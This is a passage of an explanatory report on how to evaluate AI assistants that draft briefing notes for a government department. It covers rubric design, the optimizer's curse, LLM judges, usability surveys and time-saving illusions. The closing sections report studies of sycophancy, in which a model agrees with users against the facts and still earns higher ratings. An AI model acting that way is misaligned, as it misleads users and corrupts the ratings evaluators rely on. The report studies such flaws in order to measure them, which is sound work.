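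People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase the contract never mentions, because breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need AI systems that can draw on outside norms in this way. An evaluator could take a modest step in the same direction by letting reviewers reject the top-scoring assistant for a serious fault that was not on the list, provided they give their reasons. This leaves room for favouritism, which fixed criteria are partly meant to prevent.

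### Does choosing do the same damage as optimizing?

The department is not pushing the world towards an extreme. It is choosing between two finished assistants, and that limits what an omitted aim can cost. Let *P* be the weighted total of the measured aims, *o* the score on the omitted aim and *w* its weight, so that an option's true value is *P* + *wo*. If the department picks X because X has the highest *P*, then for any rival Y

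true value of Y − true value of X ≤ *w*(*o*(Y) − *o*(X))

Suppose the department forgets ease of checking and weights accuracy at 0.7 and time saved at 0.3. A wins by 0.75 to 0.73. If the department restores ease of checking at a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights in proportion, B wins by 0.704 to 0.700. The omission changed the winner, but choosing A instead of B lowers the full score by only 0.004, well within the limit of 0.02. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals to limit optimization power when objectives may be wrong, and choosing from a short list is a very weak form of optimization.

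This is reassuring only if the omitted aim has a small weight or the candidates differ little on it. Neither condition holds if one assistant leaks confidential files. The theorem is also much more relevant to how the candidates were optimized than to the department's final choice, because a developer may have tried hundreds of versions against a similar test or trained on a wrongly weighted rubric.

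The department may even cause the problem by announcing its weights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists' work on jobs with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can be better, even though test scores are easy to measure. Suppliers can similarly respond to the department's weights while they prepare their bids. A criterion that is harmless in a single private comparison of finished assistants may therefore do damage in a published tender, especially one repeated every year.

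### Why the best score is usually too high

Even with the right aims and weights, the option with the highest score will probably turn out to be worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each is measured with random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, because picking the highest tends to select an option whose error made it look better than it is.

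With ten equally good options, the highest score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. This is the mean of the distribution Φ(*x*)¹⁰, which is the chance that all ten scores fall below *x*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that any one of them does. Suppose ten assistants each produce sound drafts 60% of the time, and the department grades 96 drafts from each. The standard deviation of the error is then 5 percentage points, so the winner will appear to score nearly 68% on average. If the chatbot that analysts already use produces sound drafts 65% of the time, the department could easily replace it with a worse one.

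The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 and 0.05 for those two gaps.

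The choice itself may be perfectly sensible. As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the trouble is that a naive estimate of its value is too optimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what was known about such options beforehand. In the simplest case, this pulls every score towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted score = *m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] (*x* − *m*)

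Here *x* is the measured score, *m* is the average for assistants of this kind, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true quality, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If *m* is 60 and both standard deviations are 5, the fraction is one half, and a winning score of 71 becomes 65.5. When *σ* is the same for every assistant, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing the order.

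The order can change when the errors are unequal. Suppose another assistant scores 74 on only 24 drafts, so its *σ* is 10. The fraction is one fifth and its adjusted score is 62.8, which is below that of the assistant that scored 71 on 96 drafts.

Shrinkage depends on a good estimate of *τ*, and ten scores give only a rough one. It can also underestimate an assistant that really is exceptional. A simple check is to test the winner again on fresh notes and use only the new result to estimate its quality. Trying several sets of weights and reporting the highest total would bring the problem back, because each extra set is another chance to get a high total by luck.

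### Starting from the consequences of errors

So far the weights have come from people's opinions, but they can also be based on the consequences of each kind of error. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report for the research organisation RAND, does this for systems that pick out items for intelligence analysts to read. Such a system can flag a useless item or miss a useful one. If we could put a number on the harm from each error, the best measure would be the average harm from the system's decisions. A useless item wastes a few minutes, but nobody can say with confidence how much harm a missed item does.

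Ish and colleagues therefore treat the analyst's time as a fixed budget and count how many useful items the analyst finds within it. In their invented example, 10,000 images arrive each day, 10 of them are useful, and the analyst can look at 100. Choosing at random, the analyst would find one useful image every ten days. Two systems could help:

| System | Accuracy | Useful images flagged | Useless images flagged | Useful images found in 100 viewed |
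|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 6.2 of 10 | about 200 | 3 |
| 2 | 99% | 1 of 10 | about 100 | 1 |

The less accurate system finds three times as many useful images. Accuracy is misleading here because almost all the images are useless, so a system that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

The best system can also depend on how many images the analyst has time to view. Suppose a third system flags only 30 images a day, three of them useful. An analyst who can view 30 images would find three useful ones with the third system and about one with system 1. An analyst who can view 200 would find barely more than three with the third system and about six with system 1. A manager who changes the analysts' workload may therefore need to change the system too, or at least its threshold for flagging. Ish and colleagues found that, under fairly mild assumptions, a system should flag exactly as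 many items as the analyst can review.

In their model, every item is either useful or useless, all items take equally long to read, and the analyst picks at random among those flagged. The model could be a reasonable first guide to how well the department's assistant searches the files. It does not cover the assistant's drafting, because Ish and colleagues found no comparable way to trace the effects of systems that produce analysis. For systems that write whole reports, they suggest applying the standards that human analysts already have to meet.

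The department can still use the same reasoning to compare A and B. In every 100 notes, A produces 10 faulty drafts and analysts catch half of them, so 5 mislead the minister. B produces 30 faulty drafts and analysts catch 60% of them, so 12 mislead the minister, but B also saves 40 more hours of work. Choosing B therefore means accepting seven more misleading notes to save 40 hours, or one for every 5.7 hours saved, which is most of a working day. If a misleading note does more harm than those saved hours do good, A is the better choice, although B won easily with equal weights. The department can make this judgement without putting an exact value on the harm.

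## Where do the criteria come from if people cannot list them beforehand?

The department could score assistants A and B on accuracy, time saved and ease of checking only because somebody had thought of those aims. People are not good at listing such aims. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2008 in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, even in strategic decisions for organisations. An analyst asked what makes a good briefing note may answer "accurate, short and balanced". On reading a draft, the analyst may notice that it doesn't tell the minister what will happen if the government does nothing, and realise that every good note does.

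### Criteria drift

People need criteria to grade a system's outputs, but grading the outputs changes their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem criteria drift. The researchers observed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. In EvalGen, a language model proposes criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as program code and some as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

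Nine people who had built products with language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They had to check the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. Its instructions were not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice mentioned marking an answer as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

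Even the rule about hashtags was ambiguous. One participant thought the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the sign and so matched only the second person's grades. A third participant, who was unsure about the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

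A study of nine people doing one simple task cannot show how common drift is in other work. But a briefing note has many more qualities than a list of names, so there is little reason to expect less drift when people judge one. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced.

Later tools try to draw the criteria from the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, in which a language model compares records two at a time and gives reasons for each preference. Attune merges those reasons into a list of criteria, gives the records scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, and summarises the result as rules. Users can edit the criteria and rules, or drag a record to the score they think it deserves, and Attune then recalculates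 the rest.

On 86 descriptions of casualties, Attune's first scores matched the correct triage category 60% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given a short written prompt. When both methods also had the written triage guidelines, Attune scored 86% and the prompted model 78%. Attune improved accuracy in both cases, but the guidelines improved it more, so extracting criteria from examples does not replace a profession's existing knowledge.

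Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then tried Attune on tasks from their own fields. They made a few changes to its criteria and rarely went back to them. An emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. The criteria may have been good, or the experts may not have checked them closely. Chopra and colleagues warn that the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that Attune can find only qualities that appear in the records. For example, if every draft leaves out what happens when the government does nothing, comparing the drafts will not reveal the gap.

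### What people contribute before and after seeing an answer

Someone who knows the work can notice such an omission, perhaps most easily before reading any drafts. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers. The participants wrote some criteria from the request alone, then read three answers and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same.

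| Who | Criteria from the request alone | Criteria after reading answers | Role the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Professional standards, such as a limit on added sugar | Errors, omissions, readability | Before, and again afterwards if affordable |
| Lay users | Plain language, layout, practical details | Gaps and poor presentation | Afterwards, during usability tests |
| Language models | General restatements of the request | Features the answers already had | Before, for basic checks and clearer wording |

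The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. They wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions beforehand, and added or revised only 0.6 afterwards. Each stage therefore produced criteria that the other might have missed. The models were a poor substitute for the experts. For example, one model wrote a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the answer to leave that term out.

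After reading the answers, all three groups began to favour features that those answers contained. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real criteria drift and how much is overfitting, where criteria fit a few outputs so closely that they suit no others. They therefore want experts to write criteria before seeing any output. However, the two EvalGen participants who graded outputs first found doing so very useful, and one who didn't grade first thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

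The department can do both by writing its expectations down first and revising them later if needed. Writing them down took the participants about ten minutes per request. Szymanski and colleagues have not tested their workflow in practice or shown that it leads to more reliable scores.

### A procedure for writing a rubric

Combining these ideas, the department could proceed as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

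1. Collect real tasks. The department takes 160 questions from its files, covering different subjects and levels of difficulty, and locks 60 of them away.
2. Record expectations. Three experienced analysts and someone from a minister's office read some of the other questions and write down what a good note would need.
3. Grade a first sample without fixed criteria. Working separately, they mark 20 notes as good or bad and give a reason each time. The notes come from every candidate assistant and from human analysts, in one format and without names.
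4. Write the rubric. They group their reasons, compare them with the expectations from step 2, and word each criterion so that two graders would apply it in the same way. An example of a pass and a fail helps with this.
5. Regrade the whole sample, since a criterion that somebody thought of at the fifteenth note applies to the first as well.
6. Test the rubric on fresh notes, 20 at a time. If a note has an important merit or fault that the rubric misses, they revise the rubric and return to step 5.
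7. Stop when new notes no longer change the rubric. The department then freezes it and compares the assistants on the 60 locked-away questions.

Step 5 has a parallel in law exams. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, says that an examiner who corrects a rubric during grading must document the change and regrade every script on the revised criteria. Otherwise, two candidates who wrote the same thing could get different marks.

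The stopping rule needs a number. If *n* fresh notes in a row prompt no change, the share of notes that would prompt one could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 20 unchanged notes, that share could be 14%, and after 60 it could be 5%. One quiet batch is therefore weak evidence that the rubric is complete. The calculation also assumes that the notes are a random sample of the same kind of work by the same systems. A new model or a season of pension questions would require another check, so the rubric settles only for particular systems doing particular work.

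There is some evidence that revising a rubric during the work is worthwhile. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people completed 600 writing and visual design tasks with an AI agent. A language model drafted a rubric for each task and updated it after every round using the person's edits and comments. The person could also correct the rubric. The resulting rubrics caught 16.0–22.3% more failures in imperfect work than rubrics written by models or people alone.

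### Could evaluators change the criteria to suit a favourite?

Criteria developed from one system's output could favor that system, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the department develops its rubric using only drafts from assistant A, which always sets out costs in a table. "Costs appear in a table" may become a criterion, and assistant B would then lose marks for explaining the same costs in a sentence. The rubric could also be biased against A. If the graders spend a week listing the faults in A's drafts, the rubric will cover those faults well and may miss B's entirely. Wang and colleagues score an agent's first attempt at a task against the rubric that emerged from correcting that attempt. This is a reasonable way to track one agent's progress with one person, but it would be a poor way to compare two agents.

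Separate samples and blind grading answer part of this objection. The final scores come from notes that nobody saw while writing the rubric, so nobody can have fitted the rubric to them. Graders do not know which assistant wrote each note, so they cannot deliberately favour one. But a rubric that favours A's style will also favour A's fresh notes, which is why the first sample includes notes from every candidate and from human analysts. Graders may also recognise an assistant by its style, so the department should ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each note. If they do much better than chance, the grading was not really blind.

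None of the studies described here tested whether these precautions prevent bias from criteria drift. The department can look for the bias directly, however, because it kept the expectations from step 2. Suppose the final rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria, seven of which the graders wrote before seeing any notes:

| Assistant | Seven original criteria met | Five later criteria met | All twelve met |
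|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 76% | 60% | 69% |

A wins only because of the later criteria, so the department should ask whether a minister would care about each of them or whether it merely describes how A writes. If the same assistant had won on both sets of criteria, the objection would have been much weaker.

Keeping the rubric fixed would also bias the comparison towards whichever assistant did best on the qualities people happened to think of on the first day.

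### From a rubric to a score

Once the rubric is fixed, a grader decides whether the AI's output meets each criterion. In the simplest case, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. Human experts wrote the weighted rubrics for GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks from professional work.

Expertise does not guarantee a good rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 rubrics from GDPval and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It describes nine ways in which a rubric can fail. The wording may be subjective, or the rubric may give the grader nothing to check a claim against. A criterion may combine several requirements or repeat another criterion. A rubric may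 omit something important, include something irrelevant, or be so rigid that it rejects good alternatives. Poor work may satisfy the rubric, or the weights may be wrong.

To check the weights, Aich and colleagues had a panel of five vote on whether each criterion was essential. They turned the votes into a content validity ratio,

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *n* is the number of votes for "essential" and *N* is the size of the panel. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and one vote gives −0.6. The researchers then compared the order of the criteria by this ratio with their order by weight. Twelve of the 60 rubrics had no order to compare, because all their criteria received the same ratio. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

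GPT-5.5 simulated all five experts on the panel, so the study found a disagreement between human authors and a model about what is essential. Either could be wrong, so the result does not establish that a fifth of expert rubrics are backwards. It is still a good reason to have a second group of people check the weights.

A sensibly ordered rubric can still be too lenient. An answer could fail one criterion the panel considered essential, meet all the others and still keep up to 95% of the marks, averaged over the rubrics. For a briefing note, that criterion might be getting the policy's cost right. Requiring a minimum score on such criteria would prevent a well-written note with the wrong cost from passing.

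### How well LLM judges agree with experts

People can apply a rubric themselves, but grading sixty notes from each of several assistants takes a long time, so evaluators often use an LLM judge. These judges usually do better with guidance written for the task. Nagl reports a study of German law exams that measured agreement between LLM judges and human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving one judge the sample solution and grading scheme raised its agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the study used only 87 scripts, and the same guidance lowered the agreement of another model, GPT-5.1.

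Whether an LLM judge appears to match human experts depends on what its verdicts are compared with. On a benchmark of US legal research, LLM judges reached an agreement of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached only 0.64 with one another. This does not make the LLM judges better than attorneys, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to agree with.

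An average can also hide serious mistakes. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam for candidates to an appeals board. It gave three AI-written judgments scores of 85 to 90 out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

Reporting two error rates is more informative, one for bad outputs the judge passes and one for good outputs it fails. Shankar and colleagues did this for EvalGen's checks on two sets of outputs they had graded themselves. On summaries of medical calls, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Current models may do better, but the department should still measure both rates on its own notes, separately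 for each assistant, because a judge that makes more errors on one assistant's notes than on another's can rank the worse assistant higher.

### Qualities that resist fixed criteria

Some of a judge's disagreements with experts come from the task itself. In one German mock exam that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each script with a sample solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another study, a points scheme narrowed the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94, so a rubric helps but leaves much of the disagreement.

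Part of the difficulty is that a legal question can have more than one defensible answer, and German law forbids examiners from marking such an answer wrong if it is well argued. In Nagl's example, question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who argues soundly that the answer to A is no never reaches B. Marking that answer out of ten penalises a legitimate approach, while marking it out of four lets a shorter piece of work earn full marks. The examiner has to judge what counts as comparable work, because it can't be calculated from the points.

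Briefing notes raise the same problem. If the rubric gives points for comparing three levels of rent subsidy, a note arguing that the real problem is a shortage of building land will score badly, even if it is the note the minister most needs. Nagl suggests sending answers that take an unforeseen approach to the examiner, and would also let a rubric reserve up to a tenth of the points for such merits if the grader gives a written reason. An LLM judge may be a poor choice for awarding these points. In a study of Thai bar exam answers, three examiners disagreed on issues the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority view.

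Experts can judge work without first listing every quality that matters if they compare two pieces of work on the same task, ideally without knowing who wrote them, and choose the better one. They can respond to anything they notice, including things no rubric mentions. In JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl reviews, practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Their choices between pairs had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality ranking, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.20.

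That gap probably overstates the advantage. The researchers produced the three levels by prompting, so all the qualities rose and fell together, whereas real notes are often better in one respect and worse in another. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers either. On four US law school exams, having GPT-5 use the professor's rubric to compare answers in pairs did not improve on ordinary rubric scoring.

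Choosing the better of two notes also doesn't show whether either is good enough, or why the expert preferred it. MYCIN's evaluators avoided the first problem by judging whether each prescription was acceptable, without knowing who wrote it. The department could ask its experts to choose between an assistant's note and the one an analyst wrote, say whether each is good enough to send, and explain their choice. Where their choices conflict with the rubric scores, the explanations may reveal a missing criterion.

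### When the system shapes the goal

An assistant can also influence the goals themselves, which this section has so far treated as coming from people. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 logs of people working with chat assistants on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to break each conversation into goals and checkable requirements and trace who introduced or influenced each one. The AI accounted for 11–26% of the goal-setting.

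People usually chose the overall aim, such as a day's itinerary. Assistants had a larger share in the details, introducing 33% of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Autonomous agents introduced far fewer, between 5% and 18%. Kim and colleagues also examined a small sample of requirements that users had stated themselves. Assistants had most often influenced these by producing a draft or other material that prompted the user to ask for something new.

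The method was more than 90% accurate in manual checks, but some of the logs come from older models such as GPT-4o, so the shares may be different now. People may also misjudge the AI's influence. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

This can make a test circular. Suppose an assistant always offers the minister three options. After six months the analysts expect this and add "offers three options" to the rubric. The assistant then scores well on a standard that came from its own behaviour. Ministers may decide better with three options than with two, but the score is no evidence that they do.

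In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that influence of this kind is sometimes unavoidable, because some goals become definite only during the work. They call this target emergence. Someone might start out caring equally about quality and cost, then see that all the available options cost about the same and decide that quality matters more. Adding a third option can also make the middle one more attractive. In such cases, a better questionnaire could not have uncovered a complete goal at the start, because the person did not have one.

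The argument is theoretical, although it draws on earlier research into how people form preferences. It is also hard to test, because an observer cannot easily tell whether an analyst who changes a criterion after reading a draft has discovered an old preference or formed a new one. This matters to an evaluator because a preference that the draft created may favour the draft, and so be a less fair standard for judging it than one the analyst already had.

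Some criteria are worth keeping even though the assistant influenced them. Molinaro and colleagues point out that discovering a more important goal may be a good result, even if people then complete fewer of their original ones. The note about building land is an example. The department can record whether each criterion came from the original expectations, from notes by human analysts or from an assistant's drafts, and have people who have never used the assistant review those that came from its drafts. To test the criterion of three options, it could give ministers' offices pairs of notes on the same decision, one with three options and one without, and ask which they would rather have received. It would not tell them which format the assistant tends to use.

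## Why is user-friendliness not enough?

If the department lent the assistant to twenty analysts and asked whether they liked it, the department would learn something worthwhile, but less about the assistant's usefulness than it might expect. A survey may be tempting because it takes an afternoon, while writing a rubric and grading notes can take weeks.

### What the usual instruments record

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a list of ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I found the system very cumbersome to use". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. In *SUS*, Brooke recalls writing it in the mid-1980s at Digital Equipment, a computer company. Customers came to the company's laboratory for sessions of less than half an hour, so the form had to be short.

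Brooke started with 50 statements. Twenty colleagues used them to rate two programs, one that was generally agreed to be very easy and one that even technical experts found almost impossible to use. Brooke kept ten statements that correlated strongly with one another, half of them positive and half negative. If *P* is the sum of a person's marks on the positive statements and *N* is the sum on the negative ones, the score is

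SUS = 2.5 × (20 + *P* − *N*)

If an analyst marks every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2, then *P* = 20 and *N* = 10, and the score is 75. The average system scores about 68. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Brooke chose that range because managers would grasp it quickly.

SUS measures user-friendliness well, and 8 to 12 people are enough for a fairly reliable score. But none of its ten statements concerns the quality of the finished work, and Brooke reports only a modest correlation between SUS scores and people's performance on tasks. People who had seen a system for five or six seconds, too little time to check the references in a draft, gave it scores very similar to those they gave after extended use. Scores after about ten minutes were different, and nobody has explained why.

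Brooke had earlier studied displays that help people find faults in industrial plants, and systems that help doctors make decisions. The main measures in that work were whether people reached the right conclusion, how much effort it took and how many mistakes they made. Users' opinions mattered more for office software, because a reputation for being hard to use raised support costs and put buyers off. The department's assistant is office software, but ministers will act on what it helps to write, so the department needs both kinds of measure.

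*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) used six questions to measure whether people believe a system helps them do their job and six to measure whether they find it easy to use. In two studies with 152 users, perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, compared with 0.45 for perceived ease of use. Perceived usefulness therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in reported use and perceived ease of use for about 20%, which are the squares of the correlations.

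These scales became the basis of the technology acceptance model. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) summarises it as follows: perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use determine people's intention to use a technology, and that intention predicts whether they accept it. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) reports that after 14 weeks perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions, while the small effect of ease had faded. So ease is the weaker predictor, even of use. But both scales measure only what people believe about a system, and the model predicts only whether they will accept it. People can willingly use a system every day without benefiting from it.

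Users who press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply probably do so soon after reading it, before they have acted on it, so the rating may not reflect whether the reply helped. Ratings may also depend on what people are used to. In the survey for *Beyond Benchmarks*, people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the gap, or the people who switched may have been harder to please.

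### Ease mistaken for benefit

Users often misjudge how much time an AI system saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 adults in the United States, which they preregistered by recording their plans before collecting the data. The tasks were small, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help, which was a chatbot for some and another person for the rest. A sample of 1,001 people, including 307 who had made predictions, then did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

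| | Predicted time (seconds) | Measured time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People knew roughly how long they would take alone but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than without it. Just writing the request took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than people had predicted for the whole task.

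The chatbot made the work feel easier, but by less than people had predicted. Reported effort was 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, compared with a predicted 0.90. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related study of 1,237 people, also found lower effort with AI and no difference in time. The department should count the lower effort as a benefit, but not as a sign that the work went faster.

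A little experience did not correct the mistake. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for the next tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The study covered only one sitting, and months of use might teach people more.

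All the tasks took less than five minutes, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers also excluded wrong and careless answers when they compared times, so the comparison doesn't measure quality. A briefing note takes hours, and an assistant could save much of that time. The result is still a reason to time the analysts rather than ask them how fast they worked, especially as software developers have misjudged their own speed with AI in the same way.

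### A better tool that felt worse

People can also underrate a system that makes them work harder. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), using a task much like the department's. Each of the 297 participants wrote two briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a consultancy's client.

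For the first brief, about half the participants had an extra planning panel. After they typed a request, the panel prompted them to specify the message, the reader, the result they wanted and the scope. It then offered choices about the structure of the brief and the points to cover. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps. The others had the same assistant without the panel. Nobody had the panel for the second brief.

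An LLM judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. The researchers first removed headings and other formatting because the judge had been sensitive to layout in an early round of scoring. They measured the gap between the groups with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The effects were small, at 0.29 on the first brief and 0.21 on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random brief from the planning group would beat one from the other group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second, where 50% would mean no difference.

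The planning group wrote better briefs, but after the first task they rated the AI 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported more mental load (4.71 against 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 10). A department that chose between the two versions by helpfulness ratings would have dropped the planning panel.

The low ratings had some basis, however, because the planning group spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief and the other group spent 16.4. The planning group's members noticed the extra time but could not see the benefit, because nobody had a version of the same brief written without the panel to compare with their own.

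Whether the extra 11.5 minutes were worth it depends on the value of a better brief. Let *v* be the number of minutes the department would give up to improve a brief by one standard deviation, which would lift an average brief above about 84% of the others. Counting only the first brief, the panel pays for itself if

0.29*v* > 11.5

so *v* must be more than about 40 minutes. The second brief took both groups just under 11 minutes, so the improvement there cost almost nothing. Counting both briefs, *v* need only exceed about 23 minutes. That seems a fair price for a note on which a minister will base a decision, though not for a routine reply.

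The threshold is very uncertain because the size of the effect is uncertain. Across the 95% interval for the first brief, the threshold that *v* would have to exceed ranges from about 24 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes. The other group might also have written better briefs with another 11 minutes. Kewenig and colleagues found that adjusting for time did not change the result and that spending longer was not associated with better briefs. But people may take longer because they find a task hard, so these findings do not establish what extra time alone would have done.

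The researchers did not preregister the study, and the judge agreed only moderately with human raters. On the 107 essays that both scored, the human raters put the planning group 0.44 points ahead on the first brief, while the judge put it 0.07 ahead. The human raters read the formatted versions, so layout may explain some of the larger advantage they saw. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the planning group did better than of how much better it did.

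### Agreement mistaken for quality

Users may also prefer a system because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied it at Duke University by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be supportive and gentle with criticism, and one to agree with users even against the facts. The fourth was the model's default behaviour, with no added instructions.

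On ordinary knowledge questions, all four personas got 53% to 54% right. They differed when a user kept pressing for a wrong answer. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one persona and rated it. In a separate study, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one persona. Another language model graded the emails from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accurate persona (five-point scale) | Average gain in email score |
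|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People found the accurate persona less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others, and they trusted it less than the default. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails were about equally good whichever persona had given the feedback, so the study does not show that the accurate persona was more useful. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, which may have hidden a difference.

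Naveed and Fain also point out that their personas differed in warmth as well as in agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate persona's tone rather than its independence. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy in a separate test, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a less accurate assistant. Still, one result suggests how a useful conversation might earn a low rating. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate persona and 3.6% of those with the default, although this difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Someone may well benefit from learning that a question is harder than it looked, but may not enjoy the conversation.

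For an evaluator, sycophancy is a measurement problem, because approval rises with agreement as well as with quality. Suppose that 20 of every 100 questions from analysts rest on a mistaken figure. Assistant X corrects the figure every time, and assistant Y always accepts it. Analysts give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that fit what they believe and 60% of those that contradict them. The approval rates are

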